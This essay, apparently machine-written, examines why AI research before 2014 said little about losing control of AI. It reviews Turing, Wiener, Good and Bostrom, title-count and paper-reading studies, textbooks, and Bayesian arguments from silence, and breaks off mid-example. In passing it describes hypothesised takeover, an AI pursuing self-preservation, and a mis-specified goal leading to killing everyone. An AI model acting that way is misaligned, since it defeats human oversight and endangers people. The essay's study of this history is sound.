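# Inferring AI researchers' attitudes to loss of control from the silence of the pre-2014 literature

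## The question and the possible readings of the silence

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a named research field since the summer of 1956, when ten scientists met for a six-week workshop at Dartmouth College. Over roughly the next six decades, its researchers published extensively on search, logic, vision, language and learning in journals, conference proceedings and textbooks, but very little there on the possibility of people losing control of the machines if the work succeeded.

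Hardly any AI papers from before 2014 discuss losing control of AI. People who notice this gap tend to infer from it what the researchers believed, but they draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some commentators say that the researchers had weighed the danger and dismissed it, others that it never crossed their minds, and others that a technical journal was not the place to bring it up.

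Historians have not settled the question, partly because few have worked on it. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a collection of new historical research, describes sustained scholarly attention to the subject as recent. The historian of technology Colin Garvey points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that AI insiders and developers wrote most of the existing accounts of the field. Readers who consult those accounts to learn what researchers privately thought are therefore mostly reading work by the same community.

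### Control risk, the main venues and the year 2014

Control risk is the possibility that people lose control over machines at least as intelligent as themselves. Older texts call it "takeover" or talk of AI "getting out of hand", while the usual term now is "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a range of outcomes that researchers have hypothesised for it, up to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, but cautions that loss of control need not end in catastrophe. So an author who in 1970 imagined machines escaping their makers' control was discussing control risk even if he predicted no extinction. A paper about unemployment, biased software or a fatal bug in an unintelligent program does not count as a discussion of control risk.

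The silence is a near-absence of control risk from the field's main venues, meaning its leading journals, conference proceedings and textbooks. These include the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Control risk comes up more than once in essays, popular books, workshops and newsletters, which are not counted as main venues here.

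The period ends in 2014 because two publications that year brought the question to the attention of researchers who had been able to ignore it. In April the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, published a newspaper article. In *Stephen Hawking*, the version that ran in The Independent on 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They also remarked on the silence, complaining that little serious research went into such issues outside a few non-profit institutes. In *Superintelligence*, a book published that summer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people deserved the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small.

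From 2014 on, researchers gave their views on loss of control in public. Andrew Ng, a prominent figure in machine learning, compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so we don't have to infer his attitude from what his papers leave out. The 2014 boundary is approximate, since Russell had already raised the subject on a panel at IJCAI in 2013.

### The idea was already in print

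People had already thought of the danger several times, and some of them were famous, which makes the silence harder to explain.

In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing's answer that the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing scholars still disagree about how much he was joking.

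Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote seriously about loss of control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) started from a draughts-playing program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that such a machine has already escaped its maker's complete control, because the maker no longer follows the steps by which it reaches its moves. If the machine is also fast, he warned, it may be too late to switch it off by the time people understand what it is doing. He concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

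Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that most later writers start from. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

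By 1970, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good was calling for an association to study the question and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The same timeline includes an insider, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence and that we have very little choice but to build them anyway.

So researchers could have found the idea, but that doesn't show that they had. Turing gave his talk on the radio, Wiener wrote for scientists in general, Good's paper appeared in the survey series *Advances in Computers*, and Moravec published his warning in a popular book. Someone who followed AI only through its journals could have missed all four.

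### Five readings

Imagine five researchers who each publish a technical paper in 1980. None of the papers mentions control risk.

One of the five is a logician who came across Good's paper in the library. He decided that a program can do only what its rules allow and that someone will always be able to unplug the machine. His silence reflects rejection, meaning that he considered control risk and judged it false or negligible, so he has little reason to publish on it. His argument was certainly in circulation. Wiener reported in 1960 that many people "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. However, he attributed this attitude to the man in the street, so we can't infer from his remark how many AI researchers shared it.

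Indifference covers anyone with no settled view on control risk, whether they never encountered the idea or encountered it and didn't care. A speech-recognition engineer who has never heard of I. J. Good is one example. If a colleague asked her about control risk, her answer would be a new opinion, formed after her paper went to press. Her office-mate, who saw a film about a murderous computer, argued about it over lunch and soon forgot it, is also indifferent.

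Many experts today still haven't encountered the idea, even though it is now much harder to avoid. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain common sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Yet 78% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people can worry about these risks without knowing the terminology. The survey doesn't measure what anyone thought in 1980, but it makes widespread ignorance then easier to believe.

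Another possible reading is that control risk was outside the remit of the venues where researchers published, whatever the researchers thought about it. For example, a roboticist might tell dinner guests that machines will outlive the human race, and the next morning send a journal his paper on stereo vision. The editor wants a method and results. It has never occurred to the roboticist to put the dinner conversation in the paper, and if he did, he would expect the editor to cut it.

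The third reading, that journals and conferences would have refused to discuss control risk, is a claim about publishing, whereas rejection and indifference are claims about people. It is compatible with either of them, though commentators usually present all three as rival answers to one question. A roboticist could have thought the idea silly or never have heard of it, and the paper on stereo vision would have been the same. Proof that journals would have refused any discussion of control risk would explain why print is a poor guide to researchers' attitudes, but it would not show what those attitudes were.

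The silence is usually taken to mean that researchers rejected the risk, were indifferent to it, or saw it as outside their remit. These readings leave out researchers who took loss of control seriously as a possibility but, for their own reasons, wrote nothing about it. A researcher could have been in that position in at least two ways.

She may think it is too early to work on control. Her robot takes most of an afternoon to cross a room. She accepts that machines might one day surpass their makers, but she thinks that is at least a century away and doubts that anyone in 1980 knows enough about such machines to do useful work on controlling them. This reading is postponement, in which the researcher thought control risk was possible but too distant to work on yet. She and the logician would give opposite answers if asked whether the danger is real, though their publication lists look alike.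 In another of his 1951 broadcasts, Turing took a similar view of the timing, calling the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", but he thought that was a reason to mention it.

The silence may also reflect withheld concern, meaning that the researcher was worried but kept it out of print, for example to protect funding or reputation. Suppose the fifth researcher runs a government-funded laboratory in a field that has just been through a round of cuts. She is very worried about control risk, but she knows that a sponsor might not renew a contract for work that its own director calls dangerous, and that colleagues might think her a crank. This case is a problem for anyone who infers attitudes from the literature, because her silence would usually be taken as a sign that she is not worried.

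Researchers had at least a related motive for that kind of reticence. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, one of the field's veterans, on colleagues who told each other "let us not risk losing our respectability" and who retreated from the goal of human-level intelligence to more modest tools. Nilsson was complaining about lost ambition and doesn't mention safety in the passage. Still, a researcher too embarrassed to discuss human-level machines in print is unlikely to discuss losing control of them. Evidence that anyone was reticent in this way would have to come from private papers and meeting records, such as those of a 1972 gathering of AI researchers at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy.

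A person can hold only one of the four attitudes at a time, but a field of thousands can include people who hold each of them. The sentence "AI researchers must have thought such-and-such" hides this by treating the field as if everyone in it had the same view. Ideally, we would know what share of researchers held each attitude.

### Who has drawn the inference, and what they concluded

In the best-known version, Bostrom wrote that the AI pioneers for the most part "did not countenance the possibility that their enterprise might involve risk". He said they gave the safety and ethics of creating artificial minds "no lip service—let alone serious thought", an omission he found astonishing even by the low standards of technology assessment at the time. This second claim moves from what the pioneers published to what they thought. A historian can search their publications for lip service, but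 they could have thought seriously about these questions without leaving a trace.

"Countenance" is also ambiguous, since a person can fail to countenance a possibility by never thinking of it or by refusing to admit it. The surrounding passage suggests the first meaning. Bostrom says that the pioneers mostly did not contemplate machines more intelligent than people, as if imagining machines that were merely as intelligent had exhausted their capacity for speculation. In the terms used above, he takes the silence to show indifference that came from never having thought of the idea.

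Garvey uses a harsher phrase, technical experts' "organized ignorance", in the abstract of a paper on the evolution of AI risk in America from 1956 to 1996, which he gave at the Society for the History of Technology's session *The History of AI and Its Discontents I* (2018). He says that critics such as Joseph Weizenbaum and Hubert Dreyfus rose to prominence in reaction to this ignorance. Dreyfus had called AI "the least self-critical field on the scientific scene" in 1972. By calling the ignorance "organized", Garvey seems to mean more than that the researchers happened not to have heard of the risks. But he also classes risk among the "non-technical subjects" to which the discipline paid scant attention, and that sounds like a remark about what the field covered. His "risk" is also wider than control risk, since it includes the chance that faulty software might set off a nuclear war.

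Some of the technical literature attributes the silence to a belief among researchers that the problem could wait. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a long survey of the field, says that early AI research largely neglected long-term safety because of a prevailing belief that the risks of autonomous AI were "a distant issue".

A contributor to an online forum wondered why nobody had written a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s, given how little the pioneers seemed to care, and offered three guesses. Perhaps they did care and had published plenty that he didn't know about. Perhaps they knew deep down that powerful AI was a long way off, despite their public forecasts, which would be a variant of postponement. Or perhaps the danger is so counter-intuitive that people needed another sixty years to see it. One commenter disputed the premise, saying that the share of AI writing that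 dealt with risk had stayed about the same while the total had grown roughly a thousandfold. Another suggested that before computer networks spread, switching the machine off must have seemed a good enough answer, which would make the silence a kind of rejection.

The boldest case for reading the silence as rejection appears in the comments under Muehlhauser's timeline. A reader objected that *AI Risk & Opportunity* left out the sceptics, who in his opinion were the vast majority of people remotely qualified to judge. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion before 1993. The reader replied that nobody bothers to criticise such an idea until it becomes popular, so a lack of printed objections was what one should expect from people who didn't believe it. Muehlhauser asked again for any criticism from before 1993, and the reader did not name one.

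## How little the AI literature said about losing control

Researchers published far more AI papers before 2014 than anyone could read, so a claim that they left something out has to rest on some kind of count. The person counting first chooses a corpus, which is the set of publications to search, and a list of words that should appear wherever an author discusses the topic. They also have to decide how much of each publication to search, since full texts are often harder to get than titles. Finally, they read the hits and discard those where an author used the word in another sense.

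Any of these decisions can make a field seem to have discussed loss of control more or less than it did. A search of robotics journals for "singularity", a common name for runaway machine intelligence, would mostly turn up papers on arm positions in which a robot loses the ability to move in some direction, because engineers call those singularities too. It would also miss an author who remarked on his last page, without using the word, that clever machines might get out of hand. Checking the results would remove the robot-arm papers but wouldn't find the closing remark, because nobody checks the papers that didn't match.

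### A search of 110,108 titles

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for 28 terms, including "ethics", "moral", "privacy", "unemployment", "humanity" and "sentience", and then removed by hand the matches unrelated to ethics. They wanted to know how much the field had written about ethics in general, so control risk was at most a small part of what they were looking for.

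The total is less impressive for this question than it sounds, because nearly a third of the papers come from robotics conferences and many of the others from general computing journals. About a quarter come from two AI journals and the four big conferences on AI and machine learning. The four are AAAI (run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), IJCAI, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

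Prates and colleagues list the matches year by year from 1981. Added up, their figures for the four conferences come to this:

| Conference | Papers in the corpus, to 2017 | Title matches, 1981–2013 | Title matches, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 7,179 | 27 | 28 |
| IJCAI | 7,723 | 21 | 19 |
| NIPS | 6,509 | 7 | 9 |
| ICML | 3,568 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 24,979 | 57 | 61 |

That is 57 matches in 33 years, and only nine of them date from before 2000. At NIPS there were none at all until 1999. A title with two of the words in it counts twice, so the number of papers may be lower still. Even in the best years before 2014, the rate was only about two matches per hundred titles. (For AAAI in 2004 the published table has an average of one match per paper next to a total of two matches, which must be a misprint.)

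For comparison, Prates and colleagues made two lists of technical terms, one of long-standing topics such as "planning" and "reasoning", taken partly from the chapters of a standard textbook, and one of fashionable topics such as "deep learning". No conference averaged more than 0.012 ethics words per title over any five-year span. The graph comparing ethics words with technical terms has a scale that runs to 0.3, so at its peak at least one of the technical lists was about twenty times as common as the ethics words. The fashionable terms peaked with the neural networks of the late 1980s and rose again from the early 2010s, but the ethics words did not rise substantially with them.

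The gap is real, but the comparison is a little unfair because the technical lists include "learning", "logic" and "robots". These terms come close to defining the field, so any side topic would look tiny next to them. Another side topic, such as the teaching of AI or its military uses, would have been a better baseline.

The counts also stayed low after 2014. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), which drew on data from the same Brazilian team, found that the number of papers with ethics words in their titles had increased since 2015 but that the average at major conferences was still low. By then researchers were arguing about AI's dangers in newspapers and open letters, so title counts can evidently stay low even when there is a good deal of public argument.

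### What the title search misses

None of the 28 terms is specific to control risk. The two best-known early papers on the subject show how much the results depend on the list of terms. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* would match because of the word "moral". Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is more directly about control risk but would not match, because it contains none of the terms.

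An early version of Prates and colleagues' list of search terms included "control" and "controllable". They dropped both because roboticists nearly always use them for control systems, the mechanisms that keep a motor at the right speed or an arm on its path. They also dropped "social" because it mostly led to papers on social networks. These choices were sensible for a study of ethics, but they leave out "control", a word that an author writing about control risk could hardly avoid.

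The terms that stayed on the list can also produce misleading matches. "Law" matches papers on legal reasoning, and "security" matches papers that use game theory to schedule airport patrols, which became a regular topic at AAAI in the years before 2014. Hand-checking may have removed some of these, but the paper doesn't list the matched titles, so readers can't tell how many of the 57 concern ethics in any ordinary sense, let alone loss of control. The single AAAI match from 1994 may well be Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's paper on Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which does discuss how to stop software agents from doing harm.

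The false-hit problem looks worst in a group of journals that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes on neural networks, fuzzy systems, speech processing and similar subjects. Their yearly figures total 1,048 matches by 2013, about 18 times as many as at all four conferences combined. In 1992 alone there were 33, or roughly one ethics word for every three papers, a rate that is hard to believe for journals on these subjects.

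More likely, the search picked up technical phrases such as "learning law" (the rule by which a neural network adjusts itself) and "control law" (the formula that steers a machine). "Society" might come from notices about the IEEE's own societies, if the database listed those notices as papers. These are guesses, since Prates and colleagues don't discuss the figure. They write that matches in computing journals reach 0.08 per title, but their own table gives four times that rate for 1992. It seems safest to ignore this group of journals. The same search found 31 matches by 2013 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and seven in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and those numbers are at least believable.

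The effect of searching only titles is easier to measure. Where abstracts were available, Prates and colleagues checked how often a word from the abstract also appeared in the title. Ethics words did so 11.53% of the time, so a title search misses about 88% of the ethics words in abstracts.

Dividing the number of title matches by this rate gives a rough estimate of how many abstracts contained an ethics word. The search found two matches among about 250 AAAI titles from 2013, which suggests about 17 abstracts (2 / 0.1153), or 7% of the papers instead of 0.8%. The 57 title matches at the four conferences would correspond to nearly 500 abstracts. Both estimates are crude, because the rate is an average over many different words and several decades, and a word like "privacy" probably gets into titles more readily than "humanity" does.

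Prates and colleagues argued that searching abstracts would only widen the gap between technical and ethical vocabulary, because technical words in an abstract reached the title just 8.71% of the time, even less often than ethical words. They are right about the ratio. But finding out whether researchers ever raised a subject requires the absolute number of mentions, which for ethical words is almost nine times as high in abstracts as in titles.

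They also say that including abstracts made almost no noticeable difference, with AAAI peaking at close to 0.01 matches per paper. The 0.01 is probably a mistake. It is inconsistent with the 11.53%, and the scale on the graph they refer to runs to 0.12, which fits the ninefold increase much better.

Even a search of abstracts would miss anything said at a conference outside the papers. At IJCAI in 2013, Russell subtitled his slides for *The Future of AI* "What if We Succeed?" and quoted Good on the first ultraintelligent machine. He also thanked the journal *Artificial Intelligence* for funding the panel at which he showed them. So the field's leading journal paid for a discussion of control risk at one of the field's leading conferences, but a count of that year's paper titles does not show it.

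### Reading the papers instead of searching them

Reading papers instead of searching them avoids the problem of vocabulary, but it is slow enough to limit the sample to dozens or hundreds of papers. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers, about half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

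Among other things, they scored every paper for "negative potential", meaning any harm the work might do. A paper scored 0 if it mentioned none, 1 if it mentioned some without discussing it, 2 if it discussed it, and 3 if it deepened readers' understanding of it. Two people independently scored 40% of the papers, and their scores agreed well.

Ninety-eight of the 100 papers scored 0. The two exceptions, both from 2019, are a paper about machine-written fake news and one that introduces a set of language tests. None of the papers explained why it left out possible harms, and Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the authors regarded the omission as normal.

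The older half matters most here. The published list has 47 papers from 2008 to 2010 (two from 2010 were included by mistake), and all of them scored 0. This is stronger evidence than the title count in one respect, because the annotators were looking for any negative consequence, in the parts of a paper where an author would be most likely to mention one. A sentence about losing control of intelligent machines would have counted, whatever its wording.

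The sample is still small and unusual. Even if the 47 papers had been drawn at random, finding none that mentioned some harm would be compatible with as many as 6% of all papers doing so. But Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose the most cited papers, because these both reflect and shape what the field values. A speculative paper about machine takeover would have been unlikely to attract enough citations to be included. They also read only the framing sections, so they could have missed a remark made among the experiments.

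Each paper also received a score for whether it mentioned any need in society that the work might serve, and 35 of the 47 older papers mentioned none. Most of these authors mentioned neither the good their work might do nor the harm, which makes it harder to treat the missing dangers as a special case. Why authors and editors kept to technical matters is a question about the venues.

The list can also be used to check the title search. One of the 47 papers is *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*, from NIPS 2008. "Privacy" is among the 28 ethics terms, yet the title count has no matches at NIPS in 2007, 2008 or 2009. Perhaps the paper was missing from the data, or someone doing the hand check decided that the title was about mathematics and not ethics. Either way, some titles may contain one of the words even where the table shows a zero.

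Birhane and colleagues tested whether a computer could do the reading instead. They used their annotated sentences to train simple programs, one for each value that authors had appealed to, and tried them on 300 new sentences. They scored the programs by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program flags the wrong sentences or misses the right ones. The score was about 0.5 or less for most values, but over 0.75 for values, such as accuracy, that authors express in a few stock words.

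This makes a search for control risk hard to automate, because authors have no standard phrase for it and their wording was even less settled in older papers. A program that did the search would also need examples to learn from. Birhane and colleagues didn't train a classifier for any value with fewer than 20 relevant sentences, and the main venues before 2014 may not contain 20 clear sentences on losing control.

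### The textbooks

A textbook has more room than a conference paper and can close with a chapter on the field's wider implications. The obvious one to examine is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. According to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 1,200 universities were using the book by then, and it was the 22nd most cited publication in computer science. MIRI is a non-profit that works on the control of advanced AI, so it had an interest in pointing out that such a prominent book took the subject seriously.

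In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that the field had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI but had given "little or no consideration" to what would happen if it succeeded. He and Norvig therefore called the last section of their textbook, first published in 1995, "What If We Do Succeed?". By his account, they pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusions. In *Defining Intelligence*, he describes the picture in 1994 as "fairly balanced". Russell wrote both accounts after becoming one of the best-known advocates of work on control, but anyone can check his description of the section against the printed text.

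Russell and Norvig rewrote every chapter for the second edition of 2003, and again ended with a part on the future of AI and its philosophical and ethical implications. The third edition, of 2009, was much more explicit. Its section on the ethics and risks of developing AI lists six risks. The first five, which include unemployment and a loss of accountability, get one or two paragraphs each. The sixth, headed "The Success of AI might mean the end of the human race", runs to three and a half pages.

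In those pages Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software, and consider three ways it could go wrong. It might misjudge the state of the world. For example, a missile-defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack. Its designers might give it the wrong goal. If they told it to minimise human suffering, the best solution might be to kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Or it might learn to behave in ways nobody intended, which they consider the most serious case and the only one unique to AI. Here they quote Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine in full.

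They then cite Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI on how to design a machine that stays friendly as it changes, and Stephen Omohundro on how even an innocuous chess program could endanger society. They conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owner only wants it to play chess. Both works date from 2008, so at least these passages were new in the third edition.

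The most widely used textbook complicates the picture of a silent field, because it discussed control risk openly from 2009, five years before the silence is usually said to have ended. The discussion takes up only three and a half pages, about a third of one per cent of the book, and comes in the second-to-last chapter, which a one-term course might never reach. But a lecturer who taught from the third edition had a fair chance of at least seeing the heading.

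Russell and Norvig's textbook doesn't show what other textbooks said about losing control, and it can't be used as evidence for the field's first four decades because it first appeared in 1995. Until then, students learned AI from books such as Patrick Winston's *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) and Nilsson's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980). Russell's remark about "little or no consideration" suggests that earlier authors rarely raised the subject, but it is a general recollection, not a survey of their books. Settling the question would require comparing the editions of each book in the same way.

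### What a full-text count would need

There is good evidence that before 2014 researchers very rarely made ethics the declared subject of a paper at a leading AI conference. Papers on control risk must have been rarer still, unless many researchers wrote about it under titles that, like Good's, contained no ethical vocabulary. It is also clear that researchers who wrote influential machine-learning papers around 2008 didn't mention harm of any kind when they introduced or summed up their work. Much less is known about passing remarks in the body of ordinary papers, where a researcher with a view on control risk might have mentioned it. Neither count covers the period before 1981 in any detail.

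Closing these gaps would require searching full texts, starting with the first IJCAI proceedings of 1969. The search terms should come from the older literature, and so include "ultraintelligent", "take over" and "out of hand". It would make sense to test them first on papers already known to be relevant, such as Weld and Etzioni's paper and the one in which Oscar Firschein and colleagues reported their 1973 poll of AI researchers. If the search missed either one, it would not be worth running on the rest.

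Two people would then need to read each hit in context without seeing each other's judgments. They would also have to read a random sample of the papers without hits, which is the only way to find out how much the search terms miss. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of those papers mention control risk, they would have to read about 3,000 of them and find no mention of it. Counting mentions of another consequence of AI, such as unemployment, would show whether researchers mentioned control risk unusually rarely or left out such consequences in general.

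Recent work has made it easier to code papers on a large scale. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) traces what researchers say they value over time and across branches of computer science. It covers only abstracts, with introductions and full papers planned for future work.

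## When silence counts as evidence

If the full-text search found almost no mention of losing control in AI papers from before 2014, that would establish that researchers published very little about it. Inferring what they thought about it would require an argument from silence, which is an inference from the fact that a source does not mention something.

The best-known argument from silence is in a Sherlock Holmes story. A racehorse disappears from its stable one night, nobody reports hearing the dog bark, and Holmes concludes that the dog knew the thief. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, points out that Holmes took a lot for granted, since the dog could have been asleep, someone could have drugged or fed it, or the witnesses could have missed the barking. His conclusion is still reasonable because a guard dog nearly always barks at a stranger, but it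 is much less obvious that AI researchers who worried about loss of control nearly always said so in print.

### Lange's three conditions

In 1966 the philosopher John Lange collected three conditions from handbooks of historical method. As Duncan sets them out, a historian who wants to argue from silence that an event never happened needs:

1. a surviving document that does not mention the event;
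2. an author who meant to list every event of that kind;
3. an event that the author could not have overlooked, had it happened.

To apply these to AI, we have to replace the event with a state of mind, such as a researcher's worry about control risk.

Surviving documents are no problem, since libraries hold the journals and proceedings, although nobody has yet checked them in full.

Most of the corpus fails the condition that the author meant to give a complete list, because researchers don't write papers to list their worries. Someone who writes about stereo vision also leaves out what she thinks of the arms race, and nobody concludes that she had no opinion on it. A few texts come closer to meeting the condition. When Russell and Norvig listed six risks of AI in the 2009 edition of their textbook, they were at least trying to be comprehensive. If they had left out loss of control, the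 omission would have been decent evidence about what the two of them thought.

A weaker test is whether a writer regularly recorded similar things, even if the record is incomplete. The French research laboratory ICAR, in its dictionary of argumentation, gives the example of chroniclers who report no flood. Their silence is considerably stronger evidence that there was no flood if they regularly recorded the weather. AI papers do badly on this test too, since none of the 47 influential papers from around 2008 that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned any harm. If an author never mentions misuse or lost jobs, her silence about machine takeover is weak evidence of her attitude to it.

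A researcher would know if she was worried about control risk, so a historian who claims that she wasn't worried can rule out oversight as the reason for her silence. But oversight could explain her silence if the claim is that she had come across the idea and dismissed it, because she could easily have missed Good's paper. Authors also leave out things that they can't have overlooked. Pliny the Younger wrote two detailed accounts of the eruption of Vesuvius, but Wallach (2019) notes in *Inference from absence* that he didn't mention the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum in either.

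Lange thought that an argument from silence could only suggest a conclusion, but he saw no reason to give such arguments up. Brooks (2017) goes further in *Arguments From Silence* and says that nonexistence is the correct inference from silence, as long as the historian allows for complications. He writes that every occupational group has a list of things its members need not say, a complication that matters a great deal for AI. "You can always switch it off" may have been on the AI researchers' list. If so, they did not write about control risk because they all rejected it, and a historian would not find that rejection in print.

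The historian's own interests can also mislead. The website History of Philosophy warns that what readers of old texts expect an author to mention depends largely on what they care about themselves. Bostrom found the pioneers' omission astonishing, but he was writing a book about the danger, which may have made him expect them to mention it.

### How probable was a mention?

Lange wanted a historian and a probability logician to work out together how much weight an argument from silence deserves. The philosopher Timothy McGrew did much of this work in 2014 with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In its odds form the rule is:

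posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before anyone looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. With H for the hypothesis and silence as the evidence, this becomes:

P(H | silence) / P(not H | silence) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(silence | H) / P(silence | not H)

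If the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds don't change. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give the example of Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to see from Earth. Astronomers would fail to see it whether or not it was there, so their failure is no evidence either way.

The hard part is estimating how probable the silence would be if the hypothesis were true. McGrew does this with three questions, which *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) applies to a Victorian dispute about the Gospels. How probable is it that the author noticed the fact? If he noticed it, how probable is it that he wrote it down? If he wrote it down, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the probability of a mention.

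McGrew's figures, as Milstead reports them, show how quickly the argument weakens as the answers fall. Suppose a historian starts with even odds and gives 0.9 as each answer. The probability of a mention is then 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and silence raises the probability that the hypothesis is false from 0.50 to 0.79. If each answer is 0.67, the probability that the hypothesis is false stays below 0.60.

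AI papers have survived, but historians may not know what is in them. In the corpus that Prates and colleagues searched, only about 12% of the ethics words in abstracts also appeared in titles. Even if every worried researcher had used such a word in an abstract, a historian who found none in a researcher's titles would raise the probability that the researcher was unworried only from 0.50 to 0.53.

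The weakest step in the inference is the assumption that a worried researcher would have written her worry down. In the dispute that Milstead discusses, the critic Walter Cassels argued that the Gospels of Luke and John either didn't exist or had no authority in the early second century, because the church historian Eusebius doesn't report that Papias, a bishop of that time, referred to them. Milstead answers that Papias was collecting what people remembered hearing, and that Eusebius had no interest in references to books that nobody disputed. He puts the chance that either man would have recorded the Gospels' authority at 0.4 at most. On his final figures, there was less than a 4% chance that a mention would be made and reach us, so the silence would raise a historian's probability that Cassels was right from 0.50 to only 0.51.

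A technical paper is much like Papias's collection, because its purpose gives no reason to discuss loss of control. A historian who relies on insiders' accounts of AI is arguing as Cassels did, from one author's failure to report what another said. A mention is more likely to be lost with each additional author in the chain.

According to Wallach, McGrew concluded that silence in historical texts is usually very weak evidence. It can be stronger in archaeology, because a settlement leaves many durable objects and a careful dig will probably find some. Wallach divides the probability of an empty search if nobody lived at a site by its probability if somebody did. If the search has an 80% chance of finding a trace that exists, and there is a 10% chance that a stray object has got into the site from another period, the ratio is about 5. If the chance of finding a trace is only 10%, which is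 more typical of fossil-hunting, the ratio is 1.1.

Wallach thinks that intact archives of mundane bureaucratic records can support a decent inference from absence. He also warns that a conclusion about a whole region needs more argument than one about a single site. Similarly, a complete run of IJCAI proceedings with no mention of control risk would be evidence about IJCAI, but we would need more argument to conclude that nobody discussed the subject over lunch or in a laboratory memo.

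### What an author wants people to believe

McGrew's questions cover what an author notices and whether he writes it down, but not what he wants his readers to believe. Young and colleagues account for this with a Bayesian network, a model of how several uncertain factors influence one another. In their model, what a person says depends on what he believes, the direction and strength of his bias, and how much it matters that he is accurate. His expertise determines whether he has any belief on the subject. If his belief and his bias agree, he says what he believes. If they conflict, he lies when accuracy matters little and keeps quiet when it matters a lot.

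A listener can use a speaker's silence to infer what the speaker knows. Suppose a finance minister would love to say that his tax policy has worked, but lying in parliament is illegal. If he ignores a question there about whether it has worked, he probably knows that it hasn't. If a junior politician from another department ignores the same question, he may just not know. Young and colleagues put eight versions of this story to 325 people, and the model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers.

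The model did less well in another study, about a man who said nothing when asked whether a co-worker had misbehaved at work. When the man was the co-worker's enemy, participants drew stronger conclusions from his silence in the conditions where the model predicted weaker ones. Young and colleagues suspect that participants also allowed for loyalty among co-workers, but haven't found a version of the model that includes loyalty and fits the results.

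Their account implies, oddly, that an AI researcher's silence about safety may be a sign of withheld concern. Researchers who depended on grants could have pleased their sponsors by saying that their work was safe. If a researcher had thought about the question and still said nothing, perhaps she couldn't honestly say that it was.

However, in all of these experiments somebody had asked the silent person the question. An editor who receives a paper on speech recognition does not ask whether the program might escape human control, so the author has no question to evade. She may also have been silent out of indifference, because she knew nothing about the subject. Young and colleagues add that total bans on speech may apply in other contexts, and a closed venue would resemble such a ban. Historians can therefore read the same silence in three ways, depending on what they assume about the author's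 situation.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured how often researchers with a given attitude would have mentioned control risk, so all the probabilities in this example are made up, just to show how the arithmetic works.

Suppose rejection, indifference and postponement each have a starting probability of one third. Suppose also that an author who rejects control risk has a 0.10 chance of mentioning it in a decade of publishing, perhaps to argue against it. An indifferent author has a 0.01 chance. An author who thinks the problem is real but distant has a 0.20 chance, since she might mention it in a closing paragraph about the future.

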